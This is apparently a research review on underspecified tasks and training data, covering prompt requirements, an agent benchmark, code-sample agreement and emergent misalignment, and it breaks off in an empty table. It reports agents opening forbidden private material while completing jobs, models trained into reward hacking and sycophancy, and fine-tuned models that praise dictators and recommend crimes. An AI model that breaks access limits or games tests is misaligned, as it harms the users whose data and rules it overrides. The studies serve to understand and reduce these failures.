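Models follow requirements less reliably when a prompt lists many of them, which limits how much it helps to write them all down. Yang and colleagues found that models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for gpt-4o and 79.7% for Llama-3.3, so a typical output violated three or four of them. The drop was much larger for some requirements than for others. On gpt-4o, compliance with the instruction to use analogies and examples fell by 81.3 percentage points, with no obvious conflict to explain it.

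Even so, stating a requirement in a crowded prompt seems better on average than omitting it. If a stated requirement scores at most about 98.7% and omitting it lowers the score by 22.6 points, unstated requirements average no more than about 76%. The loss from crowding matters most for requirements that the model would have met unprompted, because stating them takes up space and attention without any benefit. Some evidence suggests that less detail can help with code too. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) classifies 54 cases in which Claude Sonnet 4 failed a programming problem but solved it when given a less specific description.

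Yang and colleagues then tried to find better prompts automatically, starting from prompts with 19 requirements for Llama-3.3. An existing optimizer from OpenAI, which rewrites a prompt without running it, gave inconsistent results. So did COPRO, which tries out new prompts and keeps those whose outputs get the best general score from a language model. They therefore built two optimizers that score each prompt by how many of the listed requirements its outputs meet, including those the prompt doesn't state:

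- COPRO-R rewrites the whole prompt. It raised average accuracy by 5.8 points, often by merging related requirements and putting them in a more logical order.
- The Bayesian optimizer only decides which requirements to keep. Nineteen requirements have more than half a million possible subsets, so it uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next subset to test. With nine trials it raised accuracy by 3.8 points and shortened the prompts by over 40%, dropping about half of the requirements.

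Part of COPRO-R's advantage came from spending more on evaluation. With the same budget of $5 per run on the code-explanation task, ordinary COPRO came within 0.2 points of COPRO-R. The Bayesian optimizer shortens the prompt by dropping requirements that the current model meets anyway, so the shorter prompt depends on that model's defaults. After a model update, the developer has to run the checks again, which is possible only because the full list of requirements still exists outside the prompt.

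Models can also do worse when users supply the details gradually. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed at most one per turn. One conversation opened with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and only later mentioned how many snowballs Jay wanted, how fast he made them and how fast they melted. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance was 90% with the whole instruction at once and 65% with the pieces. The models' best runs got only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst runs on the same problem grew much larger. The models often guessed the missing details early and then held on to answers built on those guesses. The conversation fully specified the task by the last turn, so a wrong final answer did not mean that details were still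 missing.

### Finished tasks with missing constraints

An agent can act on a wrong guess before anyone reads its answer. In AM-Bench, from October 2026, Huang and colleagues wrote seven versions of each of 48 jobs, such as merging data, repairing software and scheduling meetings. One version was complete, and each of the other six left the goal, the context or the constraints ambiguous or missing. The context is the files, sources and tools the agent needs, and the constraints are rules about what it may open or change.

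The study tested two DeepSeek V4 models, two GPT-5.6 models and GLM-5.3, each with four harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and controls what information it receives. Every combination of model, harness and job version was run three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run counted as completed if it produced the required result through the required steps, and as compliant if it broke none of the original constraints, including any omitted from its version of the job. A run had to be both completed and compliant to count as a success.

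| Version of the job | Completed | Compliant | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the goal was missing, agents usually left the work visibly unfinished. This was not always a fault, because nobody answered their questions and agents that stopped to ask were counted as not finishing. Ambiguous context also led to unfinished work, and to more searching. Agents used an average of 181,000 tokens when the context was ambiguous, compared with 107,000 when they had complete instructions.

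When constraints were missing, agents finished as many jobs as before, but none of the finished runs had followed the rules. Agents asked for clarification in only 4.9% of runs with missing constraints, compared with 31.8% when the goal was missing.

The size of this effect depends partly on how the benchmark removes a constraint. In one job, the agent has to find three meeting times and draft an invitation. The complete request forbids opening protected profiles and validation packets, and the tool descriptions warn that they expose private information. The version with missing constraints drops the prohibition and the warnings, but also tells the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that opens the packet is following this request, and fails because of a rule it could not have known. The request resembles the one in *LHAW* that lost its age limits,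 since both are clear but no longer describe what the person wanted. The benchmark's instructions for writing this version allow similar wording in other jobs, so the 4.7% is poor evidence of how careful agents are when a request only omits a constraint.

The version with ambiguous constraints is a fairer test. In the meeting job, it still forbids clearly secret material, but the tool descriptions present the profile and the packet as part of submitting the result. Across all jobs, agents broke the original rules in more than half of these runs and still completed 72.3% of them.

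Checking the finished product would not have revealed the violations. In another job, the larger DeepSeek model wrote a report on website traffic in twelve runs, six with the complete request and six with ambiguous constraints. All twelve reports were byte-for-byte identical, although the agent had broken the access rules in five of the runs. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) found a similar problem in agents that search for sources and write long answers. Omitting one key detail from a question often made the answer cover less of what the person needed. Citation accuracy did not change significantly even when the question lost much more detail, so checking only the citations would not have revealed the problem.

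Nearly equal scores on complete instructions are a poor guide to how models behave on incomplete ones, a pattern that resembles model underspecification. Averaged over the four harnesses, the two GPT-5.6 models and the smaller DeepSeek model succeeded in 82–84% of runs with complete requests. Over the six incomplete versions, the DeepSeek model succeeded in 24.8% of runs and the GPT models in 17.0% and 13.6%. Because these models come from different pipelines, the comparison is not evidence that any one pipeline is underspecified.

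Repeating a run would have done little to reveal a missing constraint, because all three runs broke the rules in 91.5% of the combinations of job, model and harness.

### Ten programs that behave alike

Several methods for finding unclear programming requests assume that a model will respond to them with programs that behave differently. These methods ask a model for several programs, run them on the same inputs and treat differences in the results as a sign that the request has several readings. In July 2026, Richter and Papadakis tested whether those differences appear, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B at a temperature of 0.8. Most of their evidence comes from 378 problems in MBPP, a collection of short Python problems. Each problem had an ambiguous, an incomplete and a contradictory version of its description.

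Richter and Papadakis measured inconsistency as the chance that two of a model's programs for the same problem give different results on a random test input. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, altering the descriptions raised it 2.79-fold on average, as the detection methods would predict. But all ten of a model's programs still behaved identically on 50.3% to 73.0% of the altered MBPP problems, depending on the model and the kind of alteration. The researchers call this semantic collapse, meaning that repeated samples all follow one reading of a request that has several.

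Collapse is harmless if the shared reading is the one the person wanted, as when every program keeps the first copy of each duplicate in a list that records who arrived first. It is harmful otherwise, as in the problem about the maximum of a mixed list. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned the largest number every time, including decimals, but the problem's tests required the largest whole number. Someone who sees only the programs can't tell the two kinds of collapse apart without already knowing the intended answer or having a test that checks for it.

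For GPT-4.1-mini, the published figures also give the share of unanimous results that were wrong:

| Altered description | All ten programs behave alike | Alike and wrong | Wrong share of unanimous results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 50.3% | 23.0% | 46% |
| Incomplete | 56.1% | 32.3% | 58% |
| Contradictory | 57.1% | 49.7% | 87% |

With the original descriptions, this model's programs were alike but wrong on 11.1% of problems. When a description was ambiguous or incomplete and all ten programs were identical, they were about as likely to be wrong as right. No reading of a contradictory description agrees with all its instructions, so such descriptions are not underspecified in the sense of having several compatible readings. A model has little chance of guessing which instruction to ignore.

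A model's answers can be "alike and wrong" for reasons other than choosing the wrong reading. On LiveCodeBench, a set of difficult competition problems, models gave such answers on 18% to 32% of the original problems, and making the descriptions less specific hardly changed the rate. Those descriptions include sample inputs and outputs, which help specify what the program should do. The models were probably repeating the same mistake on problems that were too hard for them. The best evidence that openness itself causes harmful collapse is therefore the increase on MBPP, where only the descriptions changed.

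Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found more variety in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*. They wrote four ambiguous versions of each of 1,304 programming tasks, and models frequently gave programs that behaved differently from one attempt to the next. For instance, a request to "remove duplicate occurrences" from [1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5] may mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 5]. This finding is consistent with the results on collapse, because unclear requests can produce more variety on average while a large share of them produce none.

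### How much agreement proves

Some apparent collapses are only small samples. Suppose the next program has a probability ε of behaving differently from the ten already seen. The chance that ten in a row behave alike is then (1 − ε)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

After ten identical programs, the chance that the next one differs could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. If that chance were any larger, a run of ten identical programs would happen less than 5% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to the developer who reads outputs looking for a violation.

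| Identical programs in a row | Largest chance that the next one differs, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Sampling more programs can greatly reduce the share of ambiguous MBPP problems on which all of a model's programs behave identically. For Qwen3-32B, the share fell from 73.0% after ten programs to 23.8% after 25. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it fell only from 59.8% to 52.6%, so most of its collapses persisted beyond ten programs. Sampling ten programs for each of the 378 problems with Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost about $13, and Richter and Papadakis estimate that 300 per problem would cost over $391.

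A more basic limit is that the bound covers only programs that this model would write in response to this prompt, however many samples are drawn. If the model never interprets the request as the person intended, a million samples will agree and ε will be close to zero, but the request will be just as underspecified. Sampling at temperature 0 produces perfect agreement on any request. People can agree for similar reasons, as they did in AmbiBench when they all noticed the negation that no instruction had mentioned.

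We can roughly estimate how much agreement between samples should raise our confidence that a request is clear. Suppose half of all requests are clear, and that ten samples always agree on a clear one, which is the most favourable assumption possible. If they also agree on 50.3% of unclear requests, the lowest rate on the altered MBPP problems, then agreement raises the probability that the request is clear from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.503), or about 67%. At the highest rate, 73.0%, it rises to only 58%. Samples from real models sometimes disagree on clear requests too, which makes agreement even weaker evidence. These figures come from short Python problems that researchers deliberately altered, and the rates for everyday requests may be quite different.

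Disagreement at least shows that the model is unsure of something, whereas agreement is weak evidence, partly because of how developers train these models. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) argues that training rewards a single confident interpretation and penalises hedging. A model may therefore have information about an ambiguity that does not appear in its answers. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models could often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but they seldom signalled the ambiguity when asked only to answer. Adding retrieved documents to the prompt made them signal ambiguity even less often, whether or not the question was ambiguous.

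## Training data that fit more than one behaviour

Developers can also show a model what they want by fine-tuning it on examples. Like the photographs of cows on grass, these examples usually come from one kind of situation, so they fit several behaviours that would differ in other situations. A language model has already learned a great deal before fine-tuning, and this affects which behaviour it learns from the examples.

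The most studied case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow area makes a model harmful in unrelated areas. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the original experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which a model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code praised dictators and recommended crimes in answers unrelated to code. On eight questions the researchers had selected, a second model judged 20% of the answers misaligned, meaning contrary to human values. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the figure was 6%.

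A simpler example is a dataset in which every example is a medical question with a harmful answer. The data fit both "give bad medical advice" and "be harmful generally", because the two behaviours give the same answers to medical questions and the dataset contains no others. Ordinary fine-tuning only measures how well the model predicts the new answers, so it does nothing to enforce the model's earlier training to be harmless, though one could argue that this training is also part of the specification and rules out the second behaviour.

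### The narrow solution and the general one

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, investigated why models learn the general behaviour rather than the narrow one. For comparison, they needed a model that had learned only the narrow behaviour, which was hard to produce. In their preliminary results, a model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples gave bad advice in about 60% of its medical answers and was misaligned in about 40% of its answers to general questions.

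The researchers first tried mixing in good advice from other areas. A model that was harmful in general would not fit this data, but the model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad medical advice. Diluting the bad advice 1 to 12 removed the general misalignment, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. Training data that conflicted with a behaviour did not always stop the model from learning it, as with the agents that kept collecting useless shields.

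A direct penalty on changes in other areas worked better. Training then minimised

L + βD,

where L is the loss on the bad medical advice, D measures how much the model's answers in other areas have changed, and β sets the strength of the penalty. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities of the original model and those of the fine-tuned one. For two sets of probabilities p and q, it equals

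Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ),

which is zero only if they are identical. If the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, and fine-tuning reverses them, the divergence is about 1.76.

With a strong penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general test questions. The network could therefore represent the narrow behaviour, although ordinary training did not produce it. With a weaker penalty, some models also appeared to have learned only the narrow behaviour, but they became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the changes made by fine-tuning.

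Soligo and colleagues then compared the narrow and general solutions using three kinds of small change to one layer of the network. The simplest was a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the layer's activity. The other two were LoRA adapters, which keep the original weights fixed and train a small addition to them. In each case, x is the set of trained numbers and ‖x‖ is their overall size, the square root of the sum of their squares.

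A solution is more *efficient* if it reaches a low loss with a small ‖x‖. The researchers measured this by multiplying x by a range of factors and recording the loss on the medical training data. The narrow solution typically needed a larger ‖x‖ to reach its lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the general solution's.

A solution is more *stable* if small disturbances do less damage. The researchers replaced x with

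√(1 − ε²) x + εy,

where y is noise at right angles to x. If y is as large as x, the result is too, so the test changes the direction of the solution without changing its size. At every noise level ε, the loss rose more for the narrow solution. The narrow solution also did not last without the penalty. When the researchers removed it and continued training, the models became broadly misaligned.

These measurements show two ways training could favour the general reading. First, fine-tuning may favour a solution that needs only a small change, just as keeping the weights small decided between the two rooms in ridge regression. Second, the readings here differed in training loss, so they did not fit the training data equally well, even though both call for the same medical answers.

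The reason for the difference in loss is uncertain. One possibility is that a narrow model has to recognise medical questions, and each one it misses adds a lot to its loss. Suppose a general model always gives the training data's next token a probability of 0.5, so its loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. A narrow model gives that token a probability of 0.6 when it recognises the question, but only 0.001 when it doesn't. If it misses 5% of questions, its average loss is 0.83, which is higher than the general model's even though its average probability is also higher. If it misses only 1%, its loss is 0.57, which is lower than the general model's. Language models are good at recognising medical questions, so frequent misses would be surprising, and this explanation may be wrong.

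In a pre-registered survey that Soligo and colleagues mention, experts also failed to predict emergent misalignment. People naturally distinguish bad medical advice from general malice, but this distinction was a poor guide to what a network would learn easily. The outcome could still follow a regular pattern that nobody had identified, so the experts' failure doesn't show that it is arbitrary.

### How regular the outcome is

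If which behaviour a model learned were more or less random, some training runs should learn the harmful task well and still behave well elsewhere. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for such runs. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, using different schedules for the size of each training step. Some schedules repeatedly raised and lowered the step size, which might move the model towards a different solution.

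Zhang and colleagues then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better score for broad behaviour. The largest such advantage became small as they used more test questions, so much of it was probably noise. This agrees with Soligo and colleagues, whose narrow solution had a higher loss. But Zhang and colleagues searched only one model and one dataset, and they cannot tell whether the runs reached the same solution or different solutions with the same problem.

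In a broader study from November 2026, *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues found a regular relation between harmful behaviour inside and outside the training area. They use "persona" for a consistent pattern of behaviour that a short phrase can describe, such as "unsafe" or "sycophantic". Persona generalization occurs when fine-tuning on a persona in one area also produces it in others. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, varying the amount of data, the length of training and other settings.

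Let p be the share of answers that show the persona in the training area and q the share in another area. The results lay close to the line

Φ⁻¹(q) = α + βΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1. With the made-up values α = −1 and β = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe answers to 10%, 50% or 90% of medical questions would give them to about 4%, 16% or 41% of questions in the other area.

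For each of 14 pairs of areas, a single line fitted to all five models explained at least 90% of the variation. The line was less accurate for a model left out of the fit, typically explaining 67% of the variation for unsafe answers and 94% for sycophantic ones. Exceptions included an OLMo model that learned to give unsafe advice about extreme sports but carried much less of it over to medicine than the other models did.

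Most training settings moved a model along the line without changing its slope much. This was true even of weight decay, which shrinks the weights much as ridge regression does. Which layers the researchers trained mattered more. For unsafe advice that spread from medicine to do-it-yourself projects, the slope was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Training the last layers instead of the first lowered the slope for unsafe advice in all ten pairs of areas they tested, but made little difference for sycophancy, which spread almost completely either way.

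These graded results also show that "narrow" and "general" are two ends of a range. A model that gives unsafe answers to 41% of questions outside medicine falls between them.

Part of the regularity may come from initial training. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used artificial tasks to vary how much misaligned behaviour models saw before fine-tuning. More exposure made misalignment spread more widely from a hard task but had little effect for an easy one.

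### Why the seed can still matter

Other evidence suggests that chance partly determines which behaviour a model learns. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code with two random seeds each. They compared each model with a version fine-tuned on secure code, because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. Only two models became significantly more misaligned than their secure-code versions with both seeds, and three others did with only one.

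That count overstates the effect of the seed, because two results on opposite sides of a significance threshold can be quite similar. All three inconsistent models scored worse than their secure-code versions with both seeds. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, scored 0.99 points worse on a ten-point scale with one seed and 2.06 points worse with the other, but only the second difference was statistically significant.

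The order in which models learned things is better evidence. Llama-3.1-70B had learned 93% of the coding task before its truthfulness measurably declined with one seed, but with the other, the decline came before it had made measurable progress on the task. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had learned 100% of the task before the decline with one seed and 6% with the other. Schreiber and Goldstein describe the first pattern as solving the task and then generalizing, and the second as generalizing first. Two seeds per model are too few to tell how common each pattern is.

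These findings are compatible with a regular relation between areas, because the line relates two rates but doesn't determine where on it a particular run will end up. A seed that changes how strongly a model learns the harmful behaviour can move the model along the line, and may push it across a threshold if it is already close. Insecure code left many models near or below Schreiber and Goldstein's threshold, whereas bad medical advice, which is much closer to their test questions, made all 12 models significantly misaligned.

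Yang and Park saw something similar when they fine-tuned seven of their 278 small transformers with fourteen data orders each. Only the models on the boundary between good and poor generalization varied much. The seed of the initial training mattered more than the data order in their experiments, and studies that fine-tune downloaded models hold that seed fixed. The line shared by five models is some evidence that different initial training leads to similar results, but comparing five published models doesn't test what would happen if a developer retrained one of them from scratch.

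In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment often differed greatly in how often they showed each kind. A regular relation between total rates therefore does not rule out irregular differences in the kinds of misbehaviour.

### Cues that accompany every example

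The text surrounding the training examples can also affect which behaviour a model learns. Developers often place the same prefix, such as "You are a helpful assistant", before every example. If the examples teach the model to mention goblins, the data fit both "always mention goblins" and "mention goblins when this prefix appears". The model may learn to depend on the prefix, just as an image classifier may learn to depend on the grass behind the cows.

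OpenAI rewarded a model for using metaphors about creatures such as goblins under a "nerdy" persona, and the habit spread to conversations where it was inappropriate. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied how far such habits spread. The study covered 120 fine-tuned models, one for each combination of two small models, four behaviours and 15 prefixes. It measured narrowness as the rate of the behaviour under the training prefix minus its average rate under other prefixes.

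They proposed that a behaviour spreads widely if the model learns it under a prefix that resembles its default persona, the helpful assistant that appears without special instructions. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each prefix moved the network's internal activity from its default state. Behaviours learned under more distant prefixes remained more specific to those prefixes, with average correlations of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

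To test whether distance causes the difference, they first used ordinary web text to train a model to respond under a "playful" prefix as it would by default, then taught it new behaviours. The table gives each behaviour's narrowness in percentage points, where a lower number means wider spread. Sycophancy here means approving wrong solutions, and reward hacking means writing programs that pass the visible tests but fail hidden ones.

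| Preparation | Distance from default | Goblins | Sycophancy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Playful prefix made like the default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Playful prefix made like an "amnesiac" | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| "Echo" prefix made like an "amnesiac" | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Bringing the prefix closer to the default made all three behaviours spread more widely. In the last row, extra training hardly changed the distance, but sycophancy still spread more than it did without preparation, so distance does not explain the whole effect.

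The purpose implied by a request may also matter. In the original experiment on insecure code, the broad misalignment largely disappeared when the prompts presented the same code as material for a security course. However, Nadaf did not reproduce this contrast with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Copies trained on ordinary insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5–8.0% for those trained on the educational version. An internal measurement did show a small difference in the expected direction at the first training step.

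Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a model in which a cue completely determines what it learns. They fine-tuned a small Gemma model to imitate two conditional policies, Alice and Bob, about equally often. A conditional policy is a way of behaving that depends on the kind of input. Every question had the label A or B. Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the opposite. The underlying questions were the same.

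They then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. The model learned to begin almost every answer as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A but fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labelled B. When they trained on questions labelled B instead, the model learned to answer as Bob. Answering every question correctly would have fit the reward equally well, but neither of the policies the model had practised did that.

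A simple calculation shows how training chooses among policies. Suppose policy i earns an average reward rᵢ and the model uses it with probability

wᵢ = exp(ηᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ηⱼ).

The overall average reward is J = Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ. Gradient ascent, which adjusts each ηᵢ in the direction that raises J, changes it at the rate

∂J/∂ηᵢ = wᵢ(rᵢ − J).

Policies that earn less than the best reward eventually disappear. But suppose policies 1 and 2 both earn the best reward, r*. Then

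d/dt ln(w₁/w₂) = (w₁ − w₂)(r* − J).

If policy 1 starts out more common than policy 2, its lead grows for as long as any worse policy remains. Suppose policies 1 and 2 each earn a reward of 1 and start at 30% and 20%, while a third policy earns nothing and starts at 50%. By the time the third has fallen to 1%, policy 1 is at about 82% and policy 2 at about 17%, even though they earn the same reward.

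This helps explain how the same outcome can be both systematic and arbitrary. Fine-tuning a downloaded model may reliably strengthen whichever reading the model already favours. But if that initial preference depended on a random seed, repeating the initial training with a different seed could reverse the result. The calculation unrealistically assumes that the policies never change, and Barzdukas and colleagues built their models to demonstrate this kind of failure. They don't expect natural failures to look much like it.

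### Disputes about what the models learned

Some researchers doubt that models fine-tuned on bad advice learn to be harmful in general. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the harmful behaviour spreads mainly to questions that resemble the training data. They collected 822 questions that people had asked chatbots and that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal activity for each question was from its average activity for the training questions. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to the closer questions. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of models and datasets.

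The correlation uses harm scores averaged over up to 20 questions at a time, so it is probably stronger than it would be for individual questions. Still, the distances came from the original model, so they allow a prediction before fine-tuning. The correlation suggests an intermediate reading of the training data, such as "give harmful answers to questions like these", where "like these" depends on the network's own measure of similarity.

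The format of the examples also affected the outcome. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as short computer functions that returned the same advice, and rewrote insecure code as conversational advice. They report that changing the format while keeping the content reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

Li and colleagues also challenge Soligo and colleagues' finding that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets develop the same internal direction for misalignment. The directions from medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing a medical model's own direction reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing an insecure-code model's direction from the medical model raised the rate to 15.3%.

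They also object to the idea that the model adopts an evil persona. If it did, they argue, it should behave like a model that has been told to be evil. On average, harm from fine-tuned models was correlated with distance from the training data, while harm from models told to be evil showed almost no correlation. An OLMo model was a large exception. Its correlation was −0.66 when it was told to be evil and −0.65 after fine-tuning, so the two were indistinguishable by this test.

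Soligo addressed a similar objection in an online discussion, saying that whether emergent misalignment exists depends partly on what counts as "broad". She considers the step from recommending the wrong vitamin to advising someone to murder their husband a significant change of subject, even though both are advice. On this view, the phenomenon is no less real if its spread is predictable, and it would still matter to a developer who had only tested the model's medical answers.

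Nadaf's experiments offer more direct support for a shared persona. He showed the original model the same answers, attributed to either a reckless or a cautious speaker, and recorded how its internal activity differed. The differences overlapped strongly across four areas, including code. Blocking this part of the activity throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. Blocking a random part of the same size during fine-tuning had no effect.

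Nadaf's results and those of Li and colleagues may both be correct, because Nadaf found the shared structure in the original model, while Li and colleagues compared models after fine-tuning. However, Nadaf's evidence comes from a single model. Blocking the shared activity also removed the narrow harmful behaviour, so his evidence doesn't show that a model could learn the bad medical advice normally without this activity.

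He also found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four areas caused more broad misalignment than their combined separate effects would predict. This makes sense if training data act as evidence for a particular interpretation of the intended behaviour. Bad advice about medicine alone could be peculiar to that subject, but bad advice about four subjects fits "be harmful generally" much better than it fits any single narrow interpretation.

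Another objection is that ordinary features of the text may explain some of the results. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The safe advice seemed to remove the misalignment after only 40 examples and prevent it from returning. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, so the data also fitted the behaviour of writing longer answers. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again.

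## Detecting and reducing each kind

Only the person who made a request can say which reading they meant, so methods for underspecified tasks mostly look for good questions to ask that person. Methods for underspecified models search for equally accurate alternative models, choose between them, or make them agree. The two groups of methods overlap because a person's answer can also serve as a training label.

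### Questions that split the solutions in half

An assistant that asked about every detail would soon annoy its user, so each question should rule out as much as possible. Kobalczyk and colleagues choose questions by their expected information gain, the average amount by which an answer reduces uncertainty. They measure uncertainty by entropy. If solution i has probability pᵢ, the entropy in bits is

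H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

For N equally likely solutions, this equals log₂ N. Suppose the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" for k of them. A "yes" leaves k solutions and a "no" leaves N − k, so the expected entropy after the answer is

(k/N) log₂ k + ((N − k)/N) log₂(N − k).

Subtracting this from log₂ N and writing p for k/N gives the expected gain:

G(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The slope of G is log₂((1 − p)/p), which is positive when p is below 1/2 and negative above it. The gain is therefore largest, at one bit, when the question splits the solutions in half.

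Suppose a request to remove duplicates from a list of names leaves three choices open: whether to keep the first or the last copy, whether "Ann" and "ann" are the same name, and whether to change the original list or return a new one. These choices allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 programs.

| Programs for which the answer is "yes" | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.54 bits |
| 2 of 8 | 0.81 bits |
| 3 of 8 | 0.95 bits |
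| 4 of 8 | 1 bit |

Asking which copy to keep leaves four programs, asking about capital letters leaves two, and asking about the original list leaves one. No set of yes-or-no questions can average fewer than three, because the eight programs carry three bits of uncertainty and each answer removes at most one bit on average. Describing the programs one at a time and asking "Is it this one?" would take 4.4 questions on average, and sometimes seven.

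If the solutions are not equally likely, the best yes-or-no question splits the probability in half, not the number of solutions. When one program has a probability of 1/2 and seven others share the rest, asking about that one program gains one bit of information. A question with n possible answers can gain up to log₂ n bits. Asking "Which of these eight programs do you want?" would therefore identify the right program in one step, but the user would have to read all eight.

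In practice, nobody has a complete list of solutions, so Kobalczyk and colleagues have a language model write a sample of them and five possible questions, then work out the answer to each question for every solution. The user gets the question whose answers split the sample most evenly. The user's answer becomes a new requirement, and the process repeats.

The first test was a game of twenty questions, shortened to ten questions about an animal. After each answer, the guessing model listed ten animals in order of likelihood. The list scored 10 if the right animal came first and 0 if it was missing.

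| How the model chose its questions | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most even split, all candidates equally likely | 6.2 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| Most even split, using the model's own probabilities | 4.1 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| The model picked the best of five questions | 5.1 | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| The model wrote a single question | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.9 |

Using the model's own probabilities led to worse scores than treating the candidates as equally likely. A model may assign much higher probabilities to some animals than to others, but these are weak evidence of which animal the other player chose.

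In the second test, the questions were about what a program should do. For some, the user had to confirm or reject a proposed test, and for others, the user had to give the correct output for a given input. The table shows the share of programs that passed hidden tests after four questions.

| Model and problem set | Before any questions | Yes-or-no, model's choice | Yes-or-no, best split | Output, model's choice | Output, best split |
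|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, HumanEval | 44–47% | 70.8% | 85.6% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, HumanEval | 70–71% | 79.6% | 81.5% | 83.5% | 83.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, APPS | 31–33% | 62.4% | 71.3% | 69.7% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, APPS | 35–36% | 62.9% | 75.3% | 75.1% | 87.2% |

Choosing the best split helped in every row, though barely for the stronger model on the easier problems. Some of the improvement after four questions has nothing to do with ambiguity, because the researchers discarded programs that failed the new tests, which removes ordinary mistakes as well as wrong readings. The answers came from running a correct program, whereas a real user may misunderstand a question or not know the answer.

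The method depends heavily on its sample of candidates. If every sampled program follows the same reading (semantic collapse), each question has the same answer for all of them, so the estimated gain is zero even if the user wants something else. Asking for a varied list helps somewhat. Over 330 questions about animals, it raised the average estimated gain from 0.46 to 0.57 for samples of ten animals, but only from 0.58 to 0.60 for samples of thirty.

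Information gain also gives equal weight to every difference between solutions. A question about variable names might split the programs perfectly but be useless to someone who only wants to run the code. Kobalczyk and colleagues leave open how an assistant should decide whether to ask anything and when to stop asking.

### Whether models ask for the right fact

Li and colleagues built *QuestBench* from problems that each lack one value, like the one about Janet's eggs. The model chooses from a list of questions, and the structure of the problem determines which choices are correct. The logic problems give rules about an imaginary person's traits, and the planning problems ask for the shortest way to rearrange blocks whose starting positions are only partly known. The table shows how often models picked a correct question without worked examples or an instruction to reason step by step.

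| Problems | o1-preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
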